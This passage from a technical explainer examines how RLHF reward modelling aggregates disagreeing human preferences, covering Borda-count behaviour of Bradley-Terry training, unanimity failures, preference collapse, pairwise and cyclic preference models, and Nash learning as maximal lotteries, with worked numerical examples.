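| 60% miss the dangerous command | 42% | 30% |
| Annotators picture different laptops | 42% | 0% to 42% |

The last range runs from people who always picture the same laptop to people who picture one afresh each time. Repeating the question a few times can rule out some explanations. If everyone wavered, there would be about a 0.4% chance that ten people would all repeat their first choice. But remembering their first choice can make people look more consistent than they are.

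**Annotator identity.** An anonymous code for each annotator lets developers see whether the same 30% of annotators prefer the short answer on many prompts, which suggests a stable taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve results, but that reliably learning the best single policy requires full feedback from every type of user. Consistency across prompts doesn't prove a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will label consistently, but the developer should clarify the instructions before concluding that their values differ.

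Letting annotators decline to choose would show how often they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that combining this option with repeated judgments determines μ, τ and α, and that neither is enough alone. They tested the method only on simulated data. Their "no preference" category also groups together ties, refusals and incomparability, so annotators would have to say which they meant.

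An annotator's short explanation of her choice can reveal hidden context. If she writes "I assumed this was a Mac", the developer knows to add the operating system to the prompt. Explanations are less useful when she has missed something, because she can't mention a command she didn't notice. But the developer can show her another annotator's comment about the command and ask her to choose again.

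**Response times.** Repeated labels reveal only the product of attention and the true difference, so Xing looked for information outside the labels. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer it was (about 0.0001 bits per judgment), while their response times carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

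These results show that timing can add information, but not that it can identify an overlooked flaw. The experiment varied how far the bars were from the target, not how hard a given difference was to notice. Someone who misses the dangerous command may take just as long as someone comparing two equally good answers. Pointing out the command would be a more direct test, because annotators who had merely overlooked it should then switch to A.

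## Which answers win when disagreement is reduced to one score

Bradley-Terry training on evenly sampled pairs works like a vote because it ranks answers by their average win rate, or Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to earlier work by Ernst Zermelo.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

Raising answer A's score slightly changes the training loss in proportion to

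sum over rivals X of [σ(r(A) − r(X)) − P(A ≻ X)]

Here σ(r(A) − r(X)) is the model's predicted chance that A beats X, and P(A ≻ X) is the share of annotators who prefer A to X. At the best fit, no small change to a score lowers the loss, so the sum is zero. A's predicted win rate, averaged over the other answers, therefore equals its actual average win rate.

Suppose B's fitted score is higher than A's. The model then predicts that B does better than A against every other answer and beats A more than half the time. B's predicted average is therefore higher than A's, so B's actual average must be higher too.

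In the earlier example, three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B comes first, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%, even though A is the Condorcet winner and the favourite of three of the five annotators. With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
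| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

As in Xing's example, B's strong record against C reverses the comparison between A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) does the same arithmetic with five people's favourite colours and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

One can defend it because B is everybody's first or second choice, while two annotators put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to pick compromises. Critics have long complained that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason chatbots feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. That is a prediction from the mathematics, though, and other parts of training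 could produce the same blandness.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If two of the three who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 50% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists already knew about. An annotator would need some idea of how the others vote to exploit the rule.

### How strongly people care

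Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count limits the influence of strong preferences. An answer's percentile for one annotator is the share of answers she values less, counting ties as half. Its Borda count is the average of these percentiles over all annotators. An annotator can move an answer from the bottom of her list to the top, but she can't raise its percentile any further, however much she cares.

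A hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions illustrates the problem. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while some low-income students miss information they need to work out how to afford university.

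Limiting the influence of strong preferences can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of that answer far more than the value of most others.

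The makeup of the customers also contributes to the harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not represent society's preferences. A better voting rule would not correct for an unrepresentative group.

### The answers that happen to be in the sample

An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the five-annotator example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons. Below that share, B's easy wins over C count for less and A comes first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

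Developers sample answers from a language model, which often writes the same thing in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-copies. They also describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The repair depends on how the developer measures similarity, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

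Near-copies of an answer distort scores more when annotators choose from longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. When each list contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored the concise answers higher even though a large majority preferred the informative ones.

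The cause is vote-splitting. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers and pick one of the three informative ones at random, while the other 30% pick the concise one. Each informative answer then gets about 23% of the choices. The usual formula for choices from a list treats these shares as evidence about each answer separately, so it gives the concise answer the top score. An informative answer would come out on top only if more than 75% of annotators preferred informative answers. Xu and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons gave the correct order, and they say the flaw is not pronounced in standard pairwise training. Longer lists can reveal opposing camps, as the previous section explained, but only if the developer also changes the formula.

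### When each pair has one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does even though reward models can rank a majority's favourite second. Usually only one person labels each pair of answers, so the recorded preference for each pair is either 0% or 100%. Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove that under this condition the reward model gives the top score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces it.

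The proof uses the fact that training ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate. If the same answer in each pair always wins, an answer's average win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all its rivals, so no other answer can have as high an average win rate.

But the "majority" in this result is the one person who labelled each pair. Suppose a developer draws one of the five annotators at random for each pair. A is the Condorcet winner only if the labels favour it over both B and C, which happens 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. The reward model reflects the labels in every case, but most of the time the labels don't match what most people prefer.

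The result also requires that each answer's score can vary independently and that the developer has a label for every pair of answers to the prompt. The second condition is easy to meet when each prompt has only two answers, but then the theorem implies only that the model scores the chosen answer higher. The first is harder to meet because a neural network generalises between similar prompts, so labels from different people on those prompts will partly average out. As they do, the model moves back towards pooled preferences and the ordinary Borda count.

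Xiao and colleagues call the consistency largely incidental, a side effect of the cost of labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with the majority's choice before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

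### How a unanimous preference can lose

If each answer's score can be set independently, training preserves every unanimous preference. When every annotator ranks A above B, A always beats B and does at least as well as B against every other answer, so A has the higher average win rate.

Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters, so this guarantee can fail. Researchers have mostly studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers that differ in a single feature. If the feature is length, a linear reward can rank them only from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest. Suppose everyone likes the long answer best and the medium one least. The best fit still favours length, so it ranks the medium answer above the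 short one.

Adding a feature would fix that example. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that training can overrule a unanimous preference even when a linear reward could represent each annotator's ranking. Take four answers with two features:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.12 |

Four annotators value an answer at 1.1 times its detail plus its warmth. A fifth dislikes detail and values an answer at its warmth minus its detail. Answer D is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than answer A, and all five annotators prefer D. The four value D at 1.11 and A at 1.1, while the fifth values D at −0.78 and A at −1.

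Suppose the annotators always choose the answer they value more, and the developer fits a linear Bradley-Terry reward to all six pairs. The best-fitting weights are about 2.21 for detail and 1.47 for warmth. A scores 2.21 and D scores 2.17, so the reward model ranks A above D.

The four annotators value detail only 10% more than warmth, but the labels don't show how close their choices were. Because 80% of annotators chose the detailed answer over the warm one, the model weights detail about 1.5 times as heavily as warmth. With those weights, D's extra warmth doesn't make up for its missing detail, so it scores below A. The direct comparison between A and D could correct this, but the two answers are so similar that comparing them hardly affects the fit. The developer could have respected the unanimous preference for D by using any one annotator's weights.

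Taking majority votes first does not solve the problem. As Nasipuri and colleagues explain, no rule that looks only at which answer the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee unanimity when the reward must be linear. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that the failure extends to rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. For polynomials, it can occur with only three annotators and two features.

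These theorems show that for any fixed model size, there is some set of answers on which the trained model's scores contradict a preference everyone shares. They don't show that this happens with a large reward model on ordinary data. Large models also learn their features during training, whereas the linear theorem assumes fixed features. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, when comparisons are evenly spread, the scores again match unanimous preferences, but they can still contradict the majority's.

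Nasipuri and colleagues also tested a fix on a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator. Their method looks for a linear reward that breaks fewer unanimous and majority preferences, and allows each answer a small correction to its score. The corrections can't help with new answers, so a deployed model would use only the linear part. On the real data, that part broke 16% fewer preferences than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. This figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, so we can't tell from it how often training breaks unanimous ones.

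### From scores to what the model writes

Reinforcement learning turns the scores into probabilities. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(A) ∝ π₀(A) · exp(r(A)/β)

where π₀ is the policy before training. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires r(A) − β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) to be the same for every answer, which gives the formula.

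Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Every row uses the same reward model, which predicts the annotators' choices perfectly. At β = 0.1, the policy raises the 60-to-40 odds to the tenth power. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears.

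Even β = 1 reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split only if the original model writes A and B equally often. If it writes A 10% of the time, training at β = 1 raises this only to 14%, although most annotators prefer A. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, can remove this dependence on the original model. With a bonus weight of 1, the best policy is proportional to exp(r), which gives 60/40 for any original model. But without the KL penalty, the policy is no longer protected against drifting far from the original model.

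Training can magnify mistakes in the scores in the same way. In the five-annotator example, training from equal probabilities with β = 1 gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%. At β = 0.1, B gets 95% and A, which wins every majority vote, gets 5%. Xiao and colleagues propose a different target for populations whose preferences no single score fits. They would divide people into groups with consistent preferences, find the right mix of answers for each group, and weight the mixes by group size. When each annotator has a strict ranking, an answer's share is the share of people who rank it first. In the example, A would get 60%, B 40% and C nothing. Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary reward modelling does not always reach this target.

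Matching the split isn't obviously better for users, however. If both camps have firm preferences, a policy that always writes A gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. A policy that writes A 60% of the time gives only 52% of users their preferred answer on average, because it often gives each camp the other's answer. It does, however, sometimes give the minority the answer it prefers.

### What a minority loses

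Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early estimate of how badly a single reward can serve a particular group. They compare the policy trained on everyone's labels with the policy that would be best for the group, and measure both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that the gap is at least

K · ε · (1 − w) / β²

where w is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and K is a positive constant that depends partly on the answers' features. The factor 1 − w comes from averaging. If there are only two groups, the pooled preferences differ from a group's own by exactly 1 − w times the difference between the groups. A group that makes up 10% of the population is therefore much further from the average than one that makes up 90%.

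Suppose 70% of people score A 2 points above B, the other 30% score B 2 points above A, and everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. Then 65% of choices go to A. With β = 1 and a starting policy that writes A and B equally often, the trained policy also writes A 65% of the time. It falls 0.18 short of the majority's ideal policy and 0.79 short of the minority's.

The general bound assumes that each group's preferences, and the pooled preferences, fit a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. This is a strong assumption, because pooling groups that each fit the model usually produces preferences that don't, as the example of decided and indifferent annotators showed. The bound also applies only to a group that is the farthest from some other group. A centrist group between two extremes may not qualify, because each extreme differs more from the other than from the centre. The bound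 is also unreliable for very small β. A group with bounded rewards can lose only a limited amount, but the bound appears to allow an unlimited loss, so its constant cannot stay fixed as β shrinks.

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the result with two groups whose preferences they drew from a dataset of film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The minority wanted concise reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews and ignored the minority's preference for conciseness.

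That is more than pooling alone would explain. If the minority were 20% of annotators and the majority chose at random between equally positive reviews, annotators would still choose the shorter one about 60% of the time. An accurate reward model would then give shorter reviews a somewhat higher score. The experiment shows that a minority's preference can be lost in practice, but it doesn't show that every scalar reward function would have lost it. Chakraborty and colleagues responded by learning several reward functions, an approach that a later section examines.

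### The worst case for average welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall below the best possible policy for the average person. Each annotator values each answer between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (value of A − value of B)), so a higher k means annotators more reliably pick the answer they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the policy achieves, in the worst-case population that could have produced the comparisons. A distortion of 4 means the best policy would give that population four times as much value on average.

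For example, let k be 10. Ten percent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 90% value A at 0 and B at 0.025. B gets 50.6% of the choices, so a reward model scores it slightly higher, and without a KL penalty the policy always writes B. But the average value of A is 0.1, which is 4.4 times B's average of 0.0225.

Some of this loss is unavoidable when each annotator provides only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that every method then has a distortion of at least about k/2 for large k. Nash policies, which use the pairwise preferences without turning them into scores, achieve this limit. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss do worse. Without a KL penalty, their worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most on the order of k².

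With a KL penalty, the difference is much larger. *Distortion of AI Alignment* finds that RLHF's distortion can be exponentially worse than that of Nash policies, and has no upper limit if the developer does not draw the pairs of answers independently. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much value current chatbots lose. But they show that the loss can depend heavily on how the developer chose the comparisons, as the effect of near-copies suggests.

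### One score or one policy

Some of these losses would remain even if the developer recorded every preference perfectly. Suppose 60% of users firmly want A, 40% firmly want B, and the chatbot can't tell which user it is talking to. Unless the chatbot finds out what each user wants, for instance by asking, no policy can give more than 60% of users the answer they prefer. The loss to the other 40% comes from serving everyone with one policy rather than from the scalar reward.

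The film reviews are different because a review can be both positive and short, so one policy could have satisfied both groups. The loss came from how the developer turned the labels into a reward and the reward into a policy, and it was avoidable even with one model for everyone.

The fault in the five-annotator example, if it is one, lies in the Bradley-Terry fit, not in single policies or scalar functions in general. A developer could train a single policy to write A, and Copeland training would produce scalar scores that agree with every majority. Only a majority cycle would make such scores impossible.

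The Pell Grant example and the 4.4-fold loss have another cause: comparisons don't record how much people care. With two answers, a Nash policy would also give whichever one wins more than half the comparisons. Keeping the preferences in pairs instead of reducing them to one score therefore wouldn't help, and neither would computing the scores better from the same labels.

Picking a single winner can also make answers look less popular than they are. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, described in the previous section, a majority accepted the third answer on 73 of the 107 prompts, but it won on only 14. The first answer won on 57, although participants accepted the second one more often overall. With three participants per prompt, ties are common, and breaking them in favour of the earlier answer could explain much of this pattern. Choosing one winner hid the third answer's support,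 since a scalar reward could have given tied answers equal scores.

Chua and colleagues cite *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) as evidence that a model's behaviour can change with how developers handle disagreement, the annotators' demographics, the rating scale and the training method. Two developers could therefore start from the same disagreements and release chatbots that behave differently, without either deciding whose preferences should count.

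An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of score even when the labels stay the same. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

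| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, standard score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, pessimistic score | 13% | 66% |

The last row shows results for a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, with answers ranked by a value near the bottom of that range. An answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other has a wide range, so this value is low. Ranking answers this way roughly halved the rate at which harmful answers won, with little loss of helpfulness.

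The pessimistic score is still one number per answer, and a developer could use it to train one policy for everyone. It applies a different rule to the same conflict, giving more weight to the standard by which an answer does worst. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train chatbots on them, so it is uncertain how the score would affect a chatbot's answers.

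## Scoring pairs of answers instead of single answers

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. It can fit the two-to-one cycle exactly by predicting 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A. Unlike Bradley-Terry log-odds, its log-odds don't have to add to zero around a loop, because it has no separate score for each answer. They only have to change sign when the answers are swapped, so if A has a 70% chance of being preferred to B, B must have a 30% chance of being preferred to A.

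A neural network can fail to meet even that condition. Language models read text in order, so the prediction may depend on which answer comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce this effect, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Running each pair in both orders and combining the results would restore the symmetry but would require twice the computation.

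The amount of computation is already a problem for pairwise models. A reward model scores K answers with K evaluations, but K answers form K(K−1)/2 pairs. Five answers make 10 pairs, sixteen make 120 and a hundred make 4,950. NVIDIA's judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* compared sixteen answers in a loop, which took only 16 comparisons but left out the other 104 pairs.

### Giving each answer a direction

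Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this cost with their General Preference Model. The network reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but outputs a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. A simple formula then compares any two vectors. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The number of products still grows with the square of K, the number of answers, but each product takes only a few multiplications, while running the network takes billions.

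We can picture each vector as an arrow from the origin. The formula equals the product of the two arrows' lengths times the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. A therefore beats every answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Suppose three answers have arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

| Answer | Direction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
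| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The arrows for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, going anticlockwise in that order. Each answer has log-odds of 0.87 against the next, so it wins 70% of the time. The cycle sum is 2.6, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores could produce. Multiplying all the log-odds by 0.8 would give the two-to-one cycle. Zhang and colleagues keep every arrow at length 1 and have the network choose multipliers like this one for each prompt.

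If arrows can have any length, Bradley-Terry is a special case. When each answer's arrow is (r, 1), where r is its score, the formula becomes r(A) − r(B). These arrows end on a horizontal line above the origin, so they all point into the upper half of the plane and can't form a cycle, which needs arrows that go all the way round the origin.

For more complicated patterns, the model uses vectors with more dimensions. It splits them into pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors can reproduce any set of log-odds if they have enough dimensions. Ten answers have 45 log-odds, but giving each answer a single score provides only 9 free numbers to fit them. Two-dimensional vectors whose magnitudes can vary provide 17, and all 45 require ten dimensions. Zhang and colleagues tested vectors with two to eight dimensions.

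They also built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so 63% is close to the best possible for a model that scores each answer separately. The researchers created these cycles by switching from one quality to another between comparisons, so the experiment shows that the model can learn cycles but doesn't measure how often they occur in people's preferences.

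### Adding the score back

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that, in two dimensions, this model cannot represent both a cycle of three answers and a fourth answer, D, that beats all three at once. D can only beat answers whose arrows are within half a turn anticlockwise of its own, and the three arrows of a cycle are too spread out to fit within half a turn.

Four dimensions are enough for this example, because the first pair of numbers can represent the cycle and the second can represent D's advantage. The paper also claims more generally that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle prevents the model from representing an answer that beats all its members. Its proof uses a cycle whose arrows are the same in every pair of dimensions. That cycle doesn't establish the claim for four or more dimensions, because the model could produce the same log-odds using only one pair and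 use the others to represent D's advantage.

The argument works with a different cycle, made of five answers whose arrows go once round the circle in the first pair of dimensions and twice round in the second. Each answer beats the next, and the five vectors add up to zero. D's log-odds against the five must therefore also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. This holds for any four-dimensional vectors that give the same log-odds among the five answers.

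The proposed solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives each answer both an ordinary score and a vector:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is the vector formula from the General Preference Model. If the three answers in the cycle have scores of 0, D has a score of 2, and all the vectors have length 1, the cyclic term can change D's log-odds of beating each of them by at most 1. D therefore beats each one at least 73% of the time, and the other three still form a cycle.

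With two more dimensions and vectors of any length, the earlier model could do everything the hybrid can, since a score is a kind of two-dimensional vector. The hybrid's advantage is that the score is built in, so the network doesn't have to learn to represent one. In a test on artificial data with one dominant answer and a three-way cycle, both models learned which answer was dominant and then learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy than the four-dimensional version of the earlier model.

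### Whether the gains come from cycles

RewardBench 2 tests whether a preference model can pick the best of four answers. The researchers trained three kinds of model on about 80,000 human and synthetic comparisons, starting from two language models, Gemma-2B-it and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the best average accuracy for each kind:

| Preference model | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
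| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the next-best model by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. These gains are too small to establish much. The percentages imply about 1,900 questions in six categories, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, although testing the models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The paper emphasises the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but the percentages there fit a set of 102 questions, and with Llama the hybrid leads by one question.

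Even a large gain on this benchmark would not show that cycles matter. Each question has some answers that count as correct and others as wrong, so a scalar reward function could get every question right by scoring the correct ones higher. If a pairwise model does better, it must have learned something other than cycles more effectively, perhaps because the extra numbers make training easier.

Earlier results on the original RewardBench also depended heavily on the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Gemma and two-dimensional vectors, the General Preference Model scored 5.5 points higher than Bradley-Terry. When both models were retrained for the hybrid study, the gap was only 1.2 points, mainly because the new Bradley-Terry model scored about 5 points higher than the earlier one.

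The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average to zero. Otherwise, it can give some answers a general advantage, just as a score would. For one hybrid trained from Gemma, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single answer's vector. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that this term may capture some of the ordinary ranking.

The chatbots trained on these models' preferences provide better evidence, although it is evidence against cycles. In Zhang and colleagues' final round of training, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model beat a reference chatbot more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four settings. But they also wrote longer answers, which automated judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry chatbots in all four settings.

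On the length-corrected measure, the hybrid had a win rate of 43.0%, against 40.1% for Bradley-Terry, when both preference models came from Gemma. A training schedule that changed the balance between the two terms raised this to 44.75%. The schedule gave the cyclic term no weight in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score always had a weight above 1.5. With preference models from Llama, the same schedule reached 41.9%, equal weights reached 40.6%, and a reversed schedule that began with only the cyclic term reached 38.7%. The researchers interpret this as a reason to teach general quality before finer distinctions. The results also suggest that the score contributed more than the cyclic term.

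A more direct test would be to collect many human judgments on every pair among several answers to the same prompt, find loops with clearly nonzero cycle sums, and check whether the cyclic term improves predictions of new annotators' judgments on those loops. A benchmark with correct answers can't replace this test.

### Choosing answers without scores

With scores, training can push the policy towards the highest-scoring answer. If a pairwise model's preferences form a cycle, every answer loses to another one, so there is no best answer to train the policy towards.

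Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the choice into a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better one. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(A ≻ B), with A drawn from π and B from π′

Each player's objective is to maximize its win rate. The goal is to find a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above half. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, ensures that some policy guarantees a win rate of at least half when there are finitely many answers.

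In the two-to-one cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins half the time on average, whichever of the three answers its opponent writes. Against A, for example, it wins half the time when it writes A, a third of the time when it writes B and two-thirds of the time when it writes C, which averages to one half.

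If the majorities differ in size, so do the answers' shares. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The Nash policy outputs C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. In any three-way cycle, an answer's share is proportional to the majority's margin in the comparison between the other two. C gets the largest share here because the majority preferring A to B is the largest.

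The Nash policy's shares change smoothly as the population changes. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one of the three comparisons. With equal numbers of each type, the pooled preferences form the two-to-one cycle. If one type shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% and the others grow equally, the shares become 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. In that population, a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward with no KL penalty would always write the same answer, but it would switch completely to another if the first type had grown by the same amount instead.

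Pairwise models have a related advantage over reward models, whose scores depend on which answers the developer compared. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a pairwise model learns the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, regardless of which other answers are in the sample.

### Training towards the Nash policy

Developers usually can't solve the game directly because a chatbot can write too many answers, so Munos and colleagues improve the policy step by step. They also add a KL penalty for each player, with weight τ, to keep both policies close to the original model π₀. With this penalty, the game has exactly one Nash policy.

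At each step, their algorithm, Nash-MD, creates an opponent by mixing the current policy with the original:

opponent(A) ∝ π(A)^(1−ητ) · π₀(A)^(ητ)

where η is the step size. It then makes answers that do well against this opponent more likely:

new π(A) ∝ opponent(A) · exp(η × A's win rate against the opponent)

In the two-to-one cycle, suppose the original model writes the three answers equally often, and the current policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the opponent writes A 57% of the time and B and C 21% each. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%, since C usually beats A. After the update, the policy writes A 57% of the time, B 20% and C 23%. Further steps bring it closer to an even three-way mix.

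Without the pull towards the original model, repeating this update at a fixed step size would make the policy spiral away from the even mix. C would gain while A was common, then B would gain while C was common, then A would gain while B was common. Averaging all the past policies would cancel this movement, but the developer would have to store many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that with suitably shrinking steps, Nash-MD's latest policy approaches the Nash policy without averaging. After T steps, its KL distance from the Nash policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)).

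For a language model, the algorithm approximates these updates by sampling. The policy generates one answer, the opponent generates another, and the reward is the pairwise model's estimate of the chance that the policy's answer wins. Each answer still receives a number at each step, but that number depends on the answer it was compared with.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of online posts, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat a policy from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. A version trained only against its own current policy won just under half the time. The researchers warn that this isn't evidence that Nash learning is superior. The two methods used different learned models, one for pairs and one for single answers, and the quality of those models could explain the result.

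### When the Nash policy mixes answers

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and with no tied pairs, the Nash policy writes more than one answer exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If A is a Condorcet winner, always writing A beats any policy that sometimes writes something else, so only the policy that always writes A can be a Nash policy. If A isn't a Condorcet winner, a majority prefers some other answer to A, and always writing that answer beats always writing A.

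The Nash policy may give only one answer even when preferences contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but a fourth answer, D, beats each of them, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The Nash policy therefore always gives D.

In the five-annotator example, where Bradley-Terry training ranks B first, the Nash policy always outputs A, because three of the five annotators prefer A to each alternative. The other two annotators get their last choice every time.

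Liu and colleagues also show that if annotators draw their rankings from the Luce model, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists among n answers shrinks roughly as 1/√n. They take this as a reason to expect Nash policies to stay diverse. But this result, like their result on cycles, assumes a fixed panel of annotators. In the larger population behind a Luce model with unequal weights, the answer with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner. A developer who measured that population's preferences accurately would get a policy that always gives that answer.

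Voting theorists studied the same solution, which they call a maximal lottery, decades before anyone applied it to language models. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Peter Fishburn. With finitely many answers and no KL penalty, a Nash policy for a prompt is a maximal lottery. There is usually only one, but ties can produce several. For example, if annotators split evenly between two answers, any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery.

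*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* trained a language model towards this target on simulated preferences between colours. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each of the three colours about 33% of the time. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's axioms. This version applies to random choices and drops the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive, so the result doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem.

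Maximal lotteries still depend partly on which answers are sampled. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of an answer can change the lottery, however close the copies are.

### What the pooled probabilities still hide

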